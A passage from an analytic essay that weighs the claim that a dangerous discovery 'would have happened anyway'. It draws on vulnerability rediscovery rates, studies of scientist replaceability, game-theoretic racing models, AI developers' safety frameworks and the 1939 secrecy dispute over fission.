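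There is much less evidence about flaws that governments keep secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools that relied on five serious flaws. Someone else had already found one of the five. Herr and colleagues mention the resulting rate of 20 percent but rightly put little weight on it.

### From a yearly rate to a wait

If the chance of rediscovery is the same every year, however long the secret has already lasted, a yearly rate converts easily into an average wait:

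expected wait in years ≈ 1 ÷ chance of rediscovery per year

If others find the flaws at a constant rate, Ablon and Bogart's figure of 5.76 percent a year implies an average wait of about 17 years. Others would find half of the flaws within 12 years, but only about one in seventeen within the first year. Someone who published one of these flaws and said it would have come out within a year anyway would usually have been wrong.

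Yet Ablon and Bogart also give an average life of only 6.9 years, which implies a rediscovery rate of about 14 percent a year. Their other yearly rate, calculated from the same records, is probably too low, because it is a median and rediscoveries come in bursts. Over 90-day periods the median is 0.87 percent, or only about 3.5 percent a year, and over 30-day periods it is zero. The 6.9-year average is probably too short, because it uses only 127 of the exploits and leaves out flaws that had vanished when programmers rewrote the code, as well as flaws in products that nobody maintained any more. As far as anyone knew, nobody else had found these flaws, so leaving them out lowers the average. The true average was probably between 7 and 17 years.

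A constant rate fits the 127 exploits fairly well. With an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the flaws should be public after 2.0 years, half after 4.8 and three quarters after 9.6. The observed times were 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years, so only the early rediscoveries came noticeably sooner than expected.

A constant rate of rediscovery fits the Android data badly. Others had reported 13.9 percent of the Android flaws within a month of the first report. At that pace, they would have reported more than 80 percent within a year, but the figure levelled off at 21.9 percent. Second finders may have quickly found the easy flaws and left the hard ones, or patches may have come out and left nobody with a reason to report those flaws again. The records don't show which explanation is right, so it would be a mistake to use the rates in *Taking Stock* to estimate how long rediscovery takes.

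The flaws that vanished made up about 10 percent of the private team's stock. Programmers removed them from current versions without knowing they were there. If the team had published one of these flaws in its first year, it could not have defended itself by saying that others would have found it eventually, because the flaw would soon have been gone, at least from the current version.

### When everyone searches with the same tools

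All of these rates date from before AI models could search code well, and the number of searches has since grown enormously. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public records and found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws that had survived for ten years or more in widely used code became several times more frequent. A flaw unnoticed since 2010 might have seemed likely to stay hidden to anyone who assumed a constant rate of discovery, but that rate can jump as soon as a new tool arrives.

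The people who maintain Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, have noticed many more duplicate bug reports. Willy Tarreau, one of the maintainers, said that the Linux security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also said that every day two people reported the same bug, which had "never happened before". On 30 April another senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the project's new documentation warns that several researchers often find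 flaws on the same day when the flaws are found with such tools.

Some of this would have happened even if the tools had nothing in common. If searchers draw flaws at random from a fixed pool, the number of matching pairs grows with the square of the number of reports. The Linux list now gets about twenty times as many reports as it did, which would produce about four hundred times as many matching pairs. But the tools probably have a lot in common. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap models the files containing 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four attempts, and 21 were found by every model.

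This test is generous to the models, because choosing the right files is a large part of the search, and Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE. An AI system had also already shown it could find these flaws. Even so, every model missed the same 11 flaws when given a briefing on the surrounding code, and the same 16 without one. Most of those 11 were in programs written in C, a language common in older infrastructure. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports a similar split for repeated searches with the same model. Of the known flaws that models found at all, 85 percent turned up in all five runs, but only 14 percent of their other reports did. Two people using the same model are therefore likely to find the same easy flaws at about the same time, but may both miss the same hard ones for years.

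Nobody in the Linux discussions measured what share of flaws a second finder now discovers within a given time, so there is no figure to compare with those from 2017. Still, it is hard to believe that a second finder now takes anything like seven years to discover an ordinary flaw in a popular program. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* quotes Torvalds as calling AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", and Linux now asks people to treat them as already public. But Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack, or from report to fix.

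The factual part of the anyway defense has become much stronger for someone who publishes a flaw after an afternoon with a widely available model, but not in the same way for the company that released the model. The people sending duplicate reports to Linux owe their success to a common source, like the four groups that found the same knot polynomial after Vaughan Jones's work. Without the model, many of those people would have found nothing. The company would have to argue that a rival was about to release something as good. It would have some evidence for this, because Lbath and colleagues found that models anyone can download could find and confirm real flaws unaided within months of the first systems to do so.

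### Why a laboratory is different

Software suits this kind of study because it has many flaws, many people look for them, and they can quickly tell whether they have found one. Ablon and Bogart's team typically needed only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. It is also fairly easy to tell whether two people have found the same flaw, since both can point to the same lines of code.

A dangerous finding in a biology laboratory may have none of these features. Perhaps five groups in the world have the equipment and permits, an experiment takes a year, and two groups that get similar results may have altered different viruses in different ways. With so few searchers, a secret could last for decades, or for only a few months if all five groups are after the same result. An average across thousands of browser flaws doesn't help predict which will happen. Wartime nuclear research, in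 which a few well-funded groups worked in secret on the same problem, is a closer comparison.

Software flaws are also easier to remedy than dangerous findings in virology. Someone who finds a flaw can usually tell the manufacturer, and if a patch arrives before someone else finds the flaw, the rediscovery does much less harm. If rediscovery is likely to come soon, that is a reason to report the flaw quickly, but it doesn't justify publishing it to everyone. A virologist who learns how to make a virus spread more easily has no manufacturer to tell, and a vaccine may take years. If a second group is only months from the same discovery, neither secrecy nor publication will leave enough time to make one.

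## If one researcher steps aside, does another take the place?

Suppose a virologist gives up a post because the next experiment looks too dangerous. The laboratory hires someone else within three months, but the newcomer prefers a different virus, and nobody does the experiment for another fifteen years. It could also happen that the post stays empty and a laboratory abroad gets the same result the following spring. Replaceability is how far someone else would do the same work if a given researcher did not, and it can be high for a post but low for a finding. The anyway defense depends on the replaceability of the finding, so it is not enough to argue that "they would only have hired somebody else."

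Even in jobs, people are less replaceable than they seem. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, because someone else would have taken it, and used this to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it withdrew this simple view and apologised for not correcting it sooner. Employers often leave a skilled post empty if the best candidate turns it down, and the next candidate may be much worse. Replacement might make a person's true effect half as large as it appears, but that can still be a great harm.

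### How much of the work is lost?

Economists can estimate how many posts disappear when people refuse to fill them. Imagine a field with 10,000 researchers, 100 of whom leave on principle. Employers compete for the rest, so pay rises. Higher pay attracts people from other fields, but it also leads employers to offer fewer posts. Elasticities measure how strong these two responses are. If the demand elasticity is 1, employers cut posts by 1 percent when pay rises by 1 percent. If the supply elasticity is 2, the same rise in pay increases the number of people willing to do the work by 2 percent. Pay rises until the two responses together close the gap of 1 percent, which happens when it has gone up by a third of a percent. By then, about 67 newcomers have joined and about 33 posts have gone. In general:

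share of the work lost = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With elasticities of 1 and 2, a third of the departing researchers' work is lost. For one person, that third is an average, since a single departure will usually change nobody's pay. But if 100 departures remove 33 posts, each removes about a third of a post on average.

Full replacement happens only if employers want exactly the same number of workers whatever they cost, or if there is an unlimited supply of people willing to start at the current pay. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives medical schools as an example of fixed demand, because the number of places doesn't depend on how many people apply. A funder that awards twenty fellowships a year, whatever they cost, also has fixed demand. If the funder has a fixed sum to spend on salaries, the demand elasticity is 1,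 because each 1 percent rise in pay means about 1 percent fewer researchers.

The same article estimates how many jobs one extra worker adds to a field, which should be about the number lost when one leaves. It suggests less than half a job in banking and consultancy, where people can easily move in from similar work, between half a job and one in charities, and close to one in highly specialised jobs. In a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. These are mostly educated guesses, since economists have measured the elasticities for few occupations. The formula also treats all workers as alike. Even if a field keeps every post filled, it could still miss a particular discovery because the only person who would have thought of it has left.

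### After a death or a dismissal

It is hard to learn much from researchers who leave by choice, because their field may already be in decline. Economists therefore study unexpected deaths, which usually have nothing to do with how the work is going.

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, compared about 34,000 small German firms where a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where none had. After a death, firms made 0.40 extra hires on average in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. They had 0.34 fewer workers than the other firms in the first year and 0.12 fewer in the second, with no clear difference after that. The gap closed partly because colleagues became more likely to stay, and because some of the workers who died would soon have left anyway. Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacing a worker cost between 65 and 278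 percent of a year's salary, and more where few people nearby had the right skills. Most of these workers were not researchers, but a small employer usually seems to need a year or two to make up for losing a worker.

*Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2026) examined industrial research by following about 3,500 people who had patented with one of 845 inventors in Germany who died unexpectedly. Those who lost a collaborator in their own organisation went on patenting at about the same rate over the next eight years. Those whose collaborator had worked elsewhere produced 8 percent fewer patents, or 14 percent fewer after weighting for quality. Organisations that were good at hiring and at recording what their staff knew coped best with losing an inventor. But output fell when the dead colleague had been a high performer. Someone who leaves a well-documented company project is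 therefore probably quite replaceable, unless they were one of the best people on it.

Those figures are for surviving colleagues, who may continue to do good work without making the discovery the dead inventor would have made. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole fields instead. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used software that groups papers by subject to define 3,076 narrow fields in which these stars had worked, and compared them with similar fields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field. Everyone else published 8.6 percent more, and within five years this increase fully offset the collaborators' decline.

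Most of the new work came from outsiders who had done little in the field before, rather than from the star's old competitors. They took up the field's mainstream questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. All of the growth was in papers that cited nothing from within the field. Much of the work was highly cited, and the number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1 percent rose by 38 percent.

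The outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Few of the stars could have kept them out directly. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and another three had edited journals. So when a leading scientist withdraws from a dangerous field, more people may enter it, with methods the scientist would not have used. They might not find the same hazard, though. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) argues that science would still have advanced if Alonzo Church's account of computation had prevailed over Alan Turing's, but it might have met different hazards.

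Azoulay and colleagues left the stars' own papers out of their counts, so their study shows that within five years outsiders made up for what the collaborators stopped writing, but not necessarily for what the star would have written. The outsiders also published no more in total than before, so they wrote less in other fields. And the stars left behind decades of published work for others to use. Their deaths are therefore a better guide to what happens when someone leaves a field midway than to what would have happened if they had never entered it, as in Hinton's thought experiment about himself.

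Replacement went much worse in Nazi Germany, where the government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in 1933. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared how these dismissals and wartime bombing affected university science departments. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. Dismissing star scientists did far more damage than other dismissals because stars attract other successful scientists.

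One reason for the contrast is that a field can draw newcomers from anywhere, whereas a German department in the 1930s could not. The dismissals also removed many people at once, including some who would have recruited the next generation. Science lost less than the departments did, because many of the scientists continued their work abroad. Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen in 1933 and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb. Waldinger's figures measure output, so they don't show whether the departments that lost scientists continued the same lines of research.

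### When few others could do it

Repeating a piece of work sometimes takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice or by watching someone else and can't fully write down. In *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) found signs of it among the coauthors of 63 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly. The quality of a coauthor's research fell significantly, and stayed lower, only if the two had worked on very similar subjects. Si and Wang take this to mean that the star had been passing on tacit knowledge that only a close colleague could absorb. Close colleagues may also have lost other things, such as the star's help in choosing problems, but even the people who knew the work best could not simply continue it at the same standard.

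Tacit knowledge also limits what beginners can learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices attempted complex biological tasks in a real laboratory, some of them with help from language models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because skills such as keeping a culture free of contamination, or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but better text may not help much with this difficulty. A virologist whose experiment depends on such skills is harder to replace than one would guess from the published method.

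A researcher pursuing an unfashionable idea can be hard to replace even if thousands of people have the skill to do the work. Researchers who are almost alone in pursuing a dangerous idea can therefore delay it the longest by stopping. The evidence from the deaths of star scientists fits this fairly well. Outsiders mainly moved into fields that had lost one of the more highly cited stars. After the deaths of less cited stars, the increase in outsiders' work was small and may have been zero.

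Rare equipment makes it easier to fill a researcher's place but harder to replace the result they would have produced. If only a few laboratories can safely handle a certain virus, researchers will usually be queuing for bench space, and anyone who gives up a place will lose it to the next person within weeks. But that person may have come to study something else. Azoulay and colleagues expect that where research needs costly, specialised equipment, the rules for sharing it tend to favour insiders. Insiders may be more likely than newcomers to continue in the same direction.

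AI agents that do research are making some of these skills much less scarce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that agents can already produce, or soon will, more of the results, papers, proofs and code that institutions use to judge researchers. This makes the supply elasticity in the formula very large. Anyone who can pay for the computing can put another thousand agents to work at about the same price per agent, so the share of the work lost when one theorist withdraws falls towards zero. Experimental work is changing more slowly. The agents in that study designed programmes of experiments in catalysis, but nobody has run them yet.

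Even when AI agents do the research, someone usually has to decide which question is worth asking. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (Salatino, Scherp and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers shifting from creating to curating, handing over the intellectual work but keeping responsibility for it. If this is right, refusing to carry out a dangerous calculation will soon make hardly any difference, because an agent could do it instead, but not suggesting the calculation in the first place might still make a large difference. That difference would shrink if agents became good at choosing questions, or if cheap research drew in many more people to choose them, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes as possible.

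### Would the replacement be less careful?

Researchers who worry about a danger sometimes stay in the field because they think a less careful person would take their place. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory, and stipulated that a keener colleague would take it if George refused. In real life, the claim that someone else would step in needs evidence.

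A researcher who stays because she is more careful than her replacements must be careful enough to offset the extra work that gets done. Suppose that harm is proportional to the amount of work done, and that a third of the work would be lost if she left. Her replacements would do the other two-thirds, so staying reduces the harm only if her care makes the work more than a third less harmful than it would be in their hands. In a highly specialised job, where 90 percent of the work would be lost, she would have to make it more than 90 percent less harmful. A researcher can't consistently claim both that hardly anyone has her skills and that somebody else would certainly do her work.

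Her ability matters too. As 80,000 Hours points out, the person who gets a job is usually the best candidate, and a careful, brilliant researcher may bring a hazard closer than a careless, mediocre one. The candidate she displaces will also do something else, which could be harmless or the same work for another employer.

There is little direct evidence about how careful replacements are. Jäger and colleagues found that after a worker died, firms hired people who were older and more experienced than their usual recruits, and so more like the worker they had lost. Perhaps a laboratory that loses a cautious researcher also looks for another cautious one, but the social security records used in the study don't measure caution. The outsiders who entered the fields of star scientists who had died might have been less familiar with the usual precautions, or might have brought better ones, but Azoulay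 and colleagues counted papers, grants and citations and did not count accidents.

The best argument for expecting a less careful replacement is that if everyone who is worried about a field refuses to work in it, the people who remain will be less worried on average. This concern is serious when many people refuse, although that is also when employers would have the most trouble filling their posts. When only one person refuses, the next candidate may be just as worried. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. Someone already in the job could find out who else applied, and whether the laboratory relaxed its precautions the last time a cautious colleague left.

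## How do rivals change what would have happened?

Rivals react to each other's work, but a discoverer who says a rival was two years behind usually imagines that rival carrying on exactly as before. Once a result is published, rivals know the goal is reachable, which makes it easier to justify spending years on it. The result also attracts money and people, as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did from 2020, and changes what rivals publish. Some rush into print because they expect others to do so, which was part of Frédéric Joliot's reasoning about fission in 1939. Others stop publishing because the work has started to look valuable or dangerous.

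Suppose a laboratory makes a finding that brings a weapon closer. Building the weapon would take another 12 team-years, so six teams would need two years. The laboratory does not want to build it. A rival would make the same finding two years later and has two teams that could develop it. If anyone publishes the finding, four more teams join the rival's two.

| What happens | Work starts | Teams | Danger arrives |
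|---|---|---|---|
| The discoverer publishes now | Year 0 | 6 | Year 2 |
| The discoverer keeps quiet and the rival publishes | Year 2 | 6 | Year 4 |
| The discoverer keeps quiet and so does the rival | Year 2 | 2 | Year 8 |

Publishing now accelerates the danger by two years if the rival would have published, and by six if the rival would have kept the finding secret. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected acceleration is four years. In either case, the discoverer can truthfully say that the rival was only two years behind.

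Six teams rarely do three times as much as two, because they duplicate each other's work. If six teams achieve only what four could with no overlap, the danger arrives in year 3 when the discoverer publishes now and in year 5 when the rival publishes. The acceleration is then two years or five. The lower figure doesn't change, because the rival's publication would attract the same people two years later. The higher figure depends on how many people a publication attracts and how much they get done.

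### Holding back if the others do

A rival who sees the danger might prefer that nobody published. Suppose two groups have made the same finding and would both like it to stay secret. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In the invented example below, the numbers show how good each outcome is for a group, depending on what both groups do.

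| | The other holds back | The other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Publish | 3 | 2 |

The worst outcome for a group is to hold back while the other publishes, because it loses the credit and the danger arrives anyway. In this example, that outcome is worth 0 to the group, and holding back is worth 4 if the other group also holds back. Publishing is worth 3 if the other group holds back and 2 if it publishes too. If p is the probability that the other group holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and publishing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better only if p is more than two-thirds. Two groups that each put p at 60 percent will both publish, though both would prefer that neither did.

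After both rivals publish, each can say that the other would have published anyway, and can cite the other's paper as excellent evidence. The defense is self-fulfilling, because each published expecting the other to do so. It can have this effect even before anyone publishes. A scientist who tells her colleagues that publication is inevitable is also telling them not to expect restraint from her. If this lowers a rival group's estimate of p, the chance that she will hold back, from 70 percent to 60, a group that would have held back will now publish.

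Restraint gets harder as the number of groups grows. Suppose there are six groups, each is 90 percent likely to hold back, and a single publication reveals the secret. The chance that the other five all hold back is 59 percent, so each group does better by publishing. With only one other group, the chance would be 90 percent, which is high enough to make holding back the better choice.

Some rivalries are worse than this. If publishing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each group would publish even if it were certain that the other would not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance is useless and only a rule with penalties would help. An outsider would find it hard to tell this from an assurance game, because everybody may end up publishing in both. The difference matters when the groups reach an agreement that nobody enforces, because a group that trusts the other has a reason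 to break it only in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How racing affects care

Rivals can also change how carefully the work is done. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and when μ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win safely itself, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

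If no team knows how capable it or any other team is, each chooses:

safety level = μ ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 1 and enmity at one-half, two teams both take full precautions, but six teams each choose a safety level of one-third, which leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster. Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, so the figures are only illustrations. But if a publication increases the number of teams from two to six, as in the earlier example, it may make the eventual winner much less careful as well as bringing the danger forward. A discoverer who defends publishing by saying that the rival was careful should ask whether the rival would still be careful with five competitors.

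The race also gets more dangerous as the teams learn more about each other. If the two leading teams know they are almost level, each can win by dropping a few precautions, so they drive each other's safety down towards zero. Teams that don't know whether they are ahead or behind have less reason to take that risk.

The model is too pessimistic because it treats every precaution as purely a disadvantage. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

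### The most optimistic person decides

A dangerous finding can also become public when nobody is racing. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

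These scientists all mean well, and each estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, but their estimates contain errors. Suppose publication would in fact be harmful, and each scientist has an independent 10 percent chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one publishes is 10 percent with one scientist, 41 percent with five, and 65 percent with ten.

Each of the ten therefore faces a 61 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will publish, which makes the anyway defense fairly strong as a forecast. But the one who actually publishes is likely to be the most optimistic about publishing, and so is probably the one who most underestimates the harm or overestimates the benefit. If the other nine have had the finding for a year without publishing, 61 percent is probably too high. Their silence also suggests that they think publishing would be wrong.

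Bostrom and colleagues recommend giving some weight to what the group as a whole would decide. The scientists could talk it over and vote or, if they can't talk, each could assume that everyone else is more worried and ask whether publishing still looks wise. Letting any single member veto publication would have the opposite fault, since one overly gloomy estimate could suppress something useful. This is difficult if the groups work in secret and don't know who else has the finding.

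### Races that were not happening

People sometimes race against a rival who isn't racing. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, the Gaither Report warned the American government that it was falling behind in intercontinental missiles. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty.

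The essay suggests that the scare brought forward the development and stockpiling of these missiles by around five years. That seems too long for development, because by the essay's own timeline the United States had already tested one, unsuccessfully, in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet test and five before the Gaither Report. Five years is easier to believe for the stockpile, because it would have been hard to justify building so many missiles without an enemy who seemed to be doing the same. An engineer who worked on the missiles in 1959 could sincerely have said that the world was about to have hundreds of them anyway, but the scare could still have brought that stockpile forward by years.

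American intelligence had made a similar mistake a few years earlier, when it predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, while the Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever made 93. The Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme, but the Soviets assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, the Soviets violated the treaty on an enormous scale.

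Sometimes, though, the race is real and a rival is closer than it looks. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. But the essay argues that the Soviet Union caught up so quickly only because its spies had learned so much from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs.

AI companies can easily find out whether they have rivals, because they can buy access to each other's models. It is much harder to know whether a rival would slow down if they did. A real race can still be an assurance game, in which each side races because the others do. The essay's main concern is a future American crash programme to beat a Chinese one that may not exist, and it recommends first finding out whether the Chinese programme exists. This is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, where information makes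 matters worse, because the teams in that model already know they are in a race and learn only how close the others are. Learning that the other side has only four missiles can instead show that there is no race, which is a reason to slow down.

### Rivals in the AI companies' own rules

The large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability requires. Several include marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, the models available in 2023 or the company's own previous model. If the baseline is a competitor's model, the company is using the anyway defense in advance, arguing that anyone who wanted to do harm could get the same help elsewhere.

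OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with highly dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

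The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". By May 2025 Anthropic was saying that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy completely and dropped the commitment to make its own models acceptably safe whatever others did. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the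 pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite argues that the company could always revise it and had warned that it might if others made no similar commitments. The same person accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

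Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its competitors, about models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that nobody else is close to such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own until it can match or exceed their precautions. This is a sensible way to play an assurance game, but it requires good evidence about every competitor. Neither promise applies in the more likely case, where several companies are close together and nobody is sure how careful the others are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then.

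Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a similar idea to misuse. When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it can consider how capable and well protected other public models are. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if the others are similarly capable and have few safeguards. For models that could speed up AI research, its list of considerations omits this comparison, except for security against theft. Google DeepMind (2025) had already called security a collective-action problem, since one company's protections benefit society much less if others don't adopt them.

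Meta has moved in the other direction. Under its 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level of risk only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". By that test, if two companies each had a model that could help terrorists build the same weapon, neither model would reach that level, because the terrorists could use the other one. In April 2026 Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this with a test of whether a model could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, though the old test survives in part of the definition of critical risk. Meta still considers only outcomes that people could not already bring about with existing tools, but it compares them with a world without general-purpose AI rather than one that already has its rivals' models. The new framework is looser in at least one respect, since it lets development continue with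 safeguards at the critical level, where the old one called for it to stop.

Comparing a model with a competitor's has some merit. If a dangerous model is freely available and every attacker knows about it, strict limits on a similar model may only inconvenience honest users. Williams and colleagues accept this but argue that these conditions are unlikely to hold. Attackers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find it hard to use. They may also be able to do more with two models than with either alone. The number of accidents depends on the number of users, so if a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same will harm more people. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2 percent.

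Companies also can't see much of what their competitors do. Some safeguards are secret, and others work before a model's release and leave no obvious trace. Even the company that built a model can find it difficult to judge how dangerous it is. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, although it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them.

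Small misjudgements could add up. Suppose two companies each try to match the other's safeguards but underestimate them by a tenth. Each reduces its own by a tenth, then does so again after seeing the other's reduction. After five rounds, both have lost about 40 percent of their protection, and each can blame the other. OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay above its competitor's would prevent this only if the margin were larger than the error. Even without errors, one careless newcomer can give every other company a reason to lower its safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

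A more basic problem is that marginal-risk calculations usually treat competitors as fixed. They compare a new model with existing ones and leave out the models that others will build, or release sooner, in response. Anthropic's rules are the most detailed. If the company relies on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards, how this affected its assessment, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. But these requirements do not include estimating how competitors will respond to the new model.

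## How do historians estimate what a publication changed?

Historians estimate what a publication changed by tracing who acted on it, counting the groups that were close to the same result, comparing programmes that had a piece of information with programmes that didn't, and working out how much time and material a different course of events would have needed. Nuclear fission suits all of these methods. Five powers tried to develop a bomb during the Second World War, and Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats their programmes as something of a natural experiment. Historians can also read the rivals' letters, whereas an AI company deciding whether to release a model can only guess how its rivals will respond.

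Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Germany in December 1938, when they found that uranium atoms split after neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, there could be a chain reaction, and perhaps a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission, that it might become necessary to stop publishing on the subject.

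### Who acted on the neutron count?

Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, used the physicists' papers and later interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Szilard had said he would cable if anyone agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in Nature that fission releases neutrons. At Columbia University, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues had independently found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per split. They had sent their papers to an American journal but then asked it to delay printing them. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French group to ask them to delay publication too. Leading physicists in Britain and a group in Washington promised to support the plan. Joliot replied that he preferred to publish, and on 22 April Nature printed his group's estimate of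 three to four neutrons per split.

The French had several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the group needed a reputation for being first to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. And they believed that scientists everywhere were working hard on the same question, though Weart found only one other group, at Columbia, doing a similar experiment. A press release had probably misled them too, by describing their March result as confirming one that the Washington physicists had already announced. Those physicists had seen a different kind of neutron, which emerges some seconds after the split and reveals little about chain reactions. Like the structural biologists who greatly overestimated their chance of being beaten, the French overestimated the competition.

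The Columbia group had an estimate of the neutron count about a month before the French paper appeared, so Joliot could truthfully have said that a rival already had the result. But that rival was asking him not to publish, and it released its own papers only after he refused. The two groups were in something like the assurance game, and Joliot's expectation that others would publish helped cause them to do so.

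Columbia's paper would also have been less alarming, because its estimate of about two neutrons per fission made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French estimate was too high, and it probably convinced more people that a chain reaction would work than an accurate one would have.

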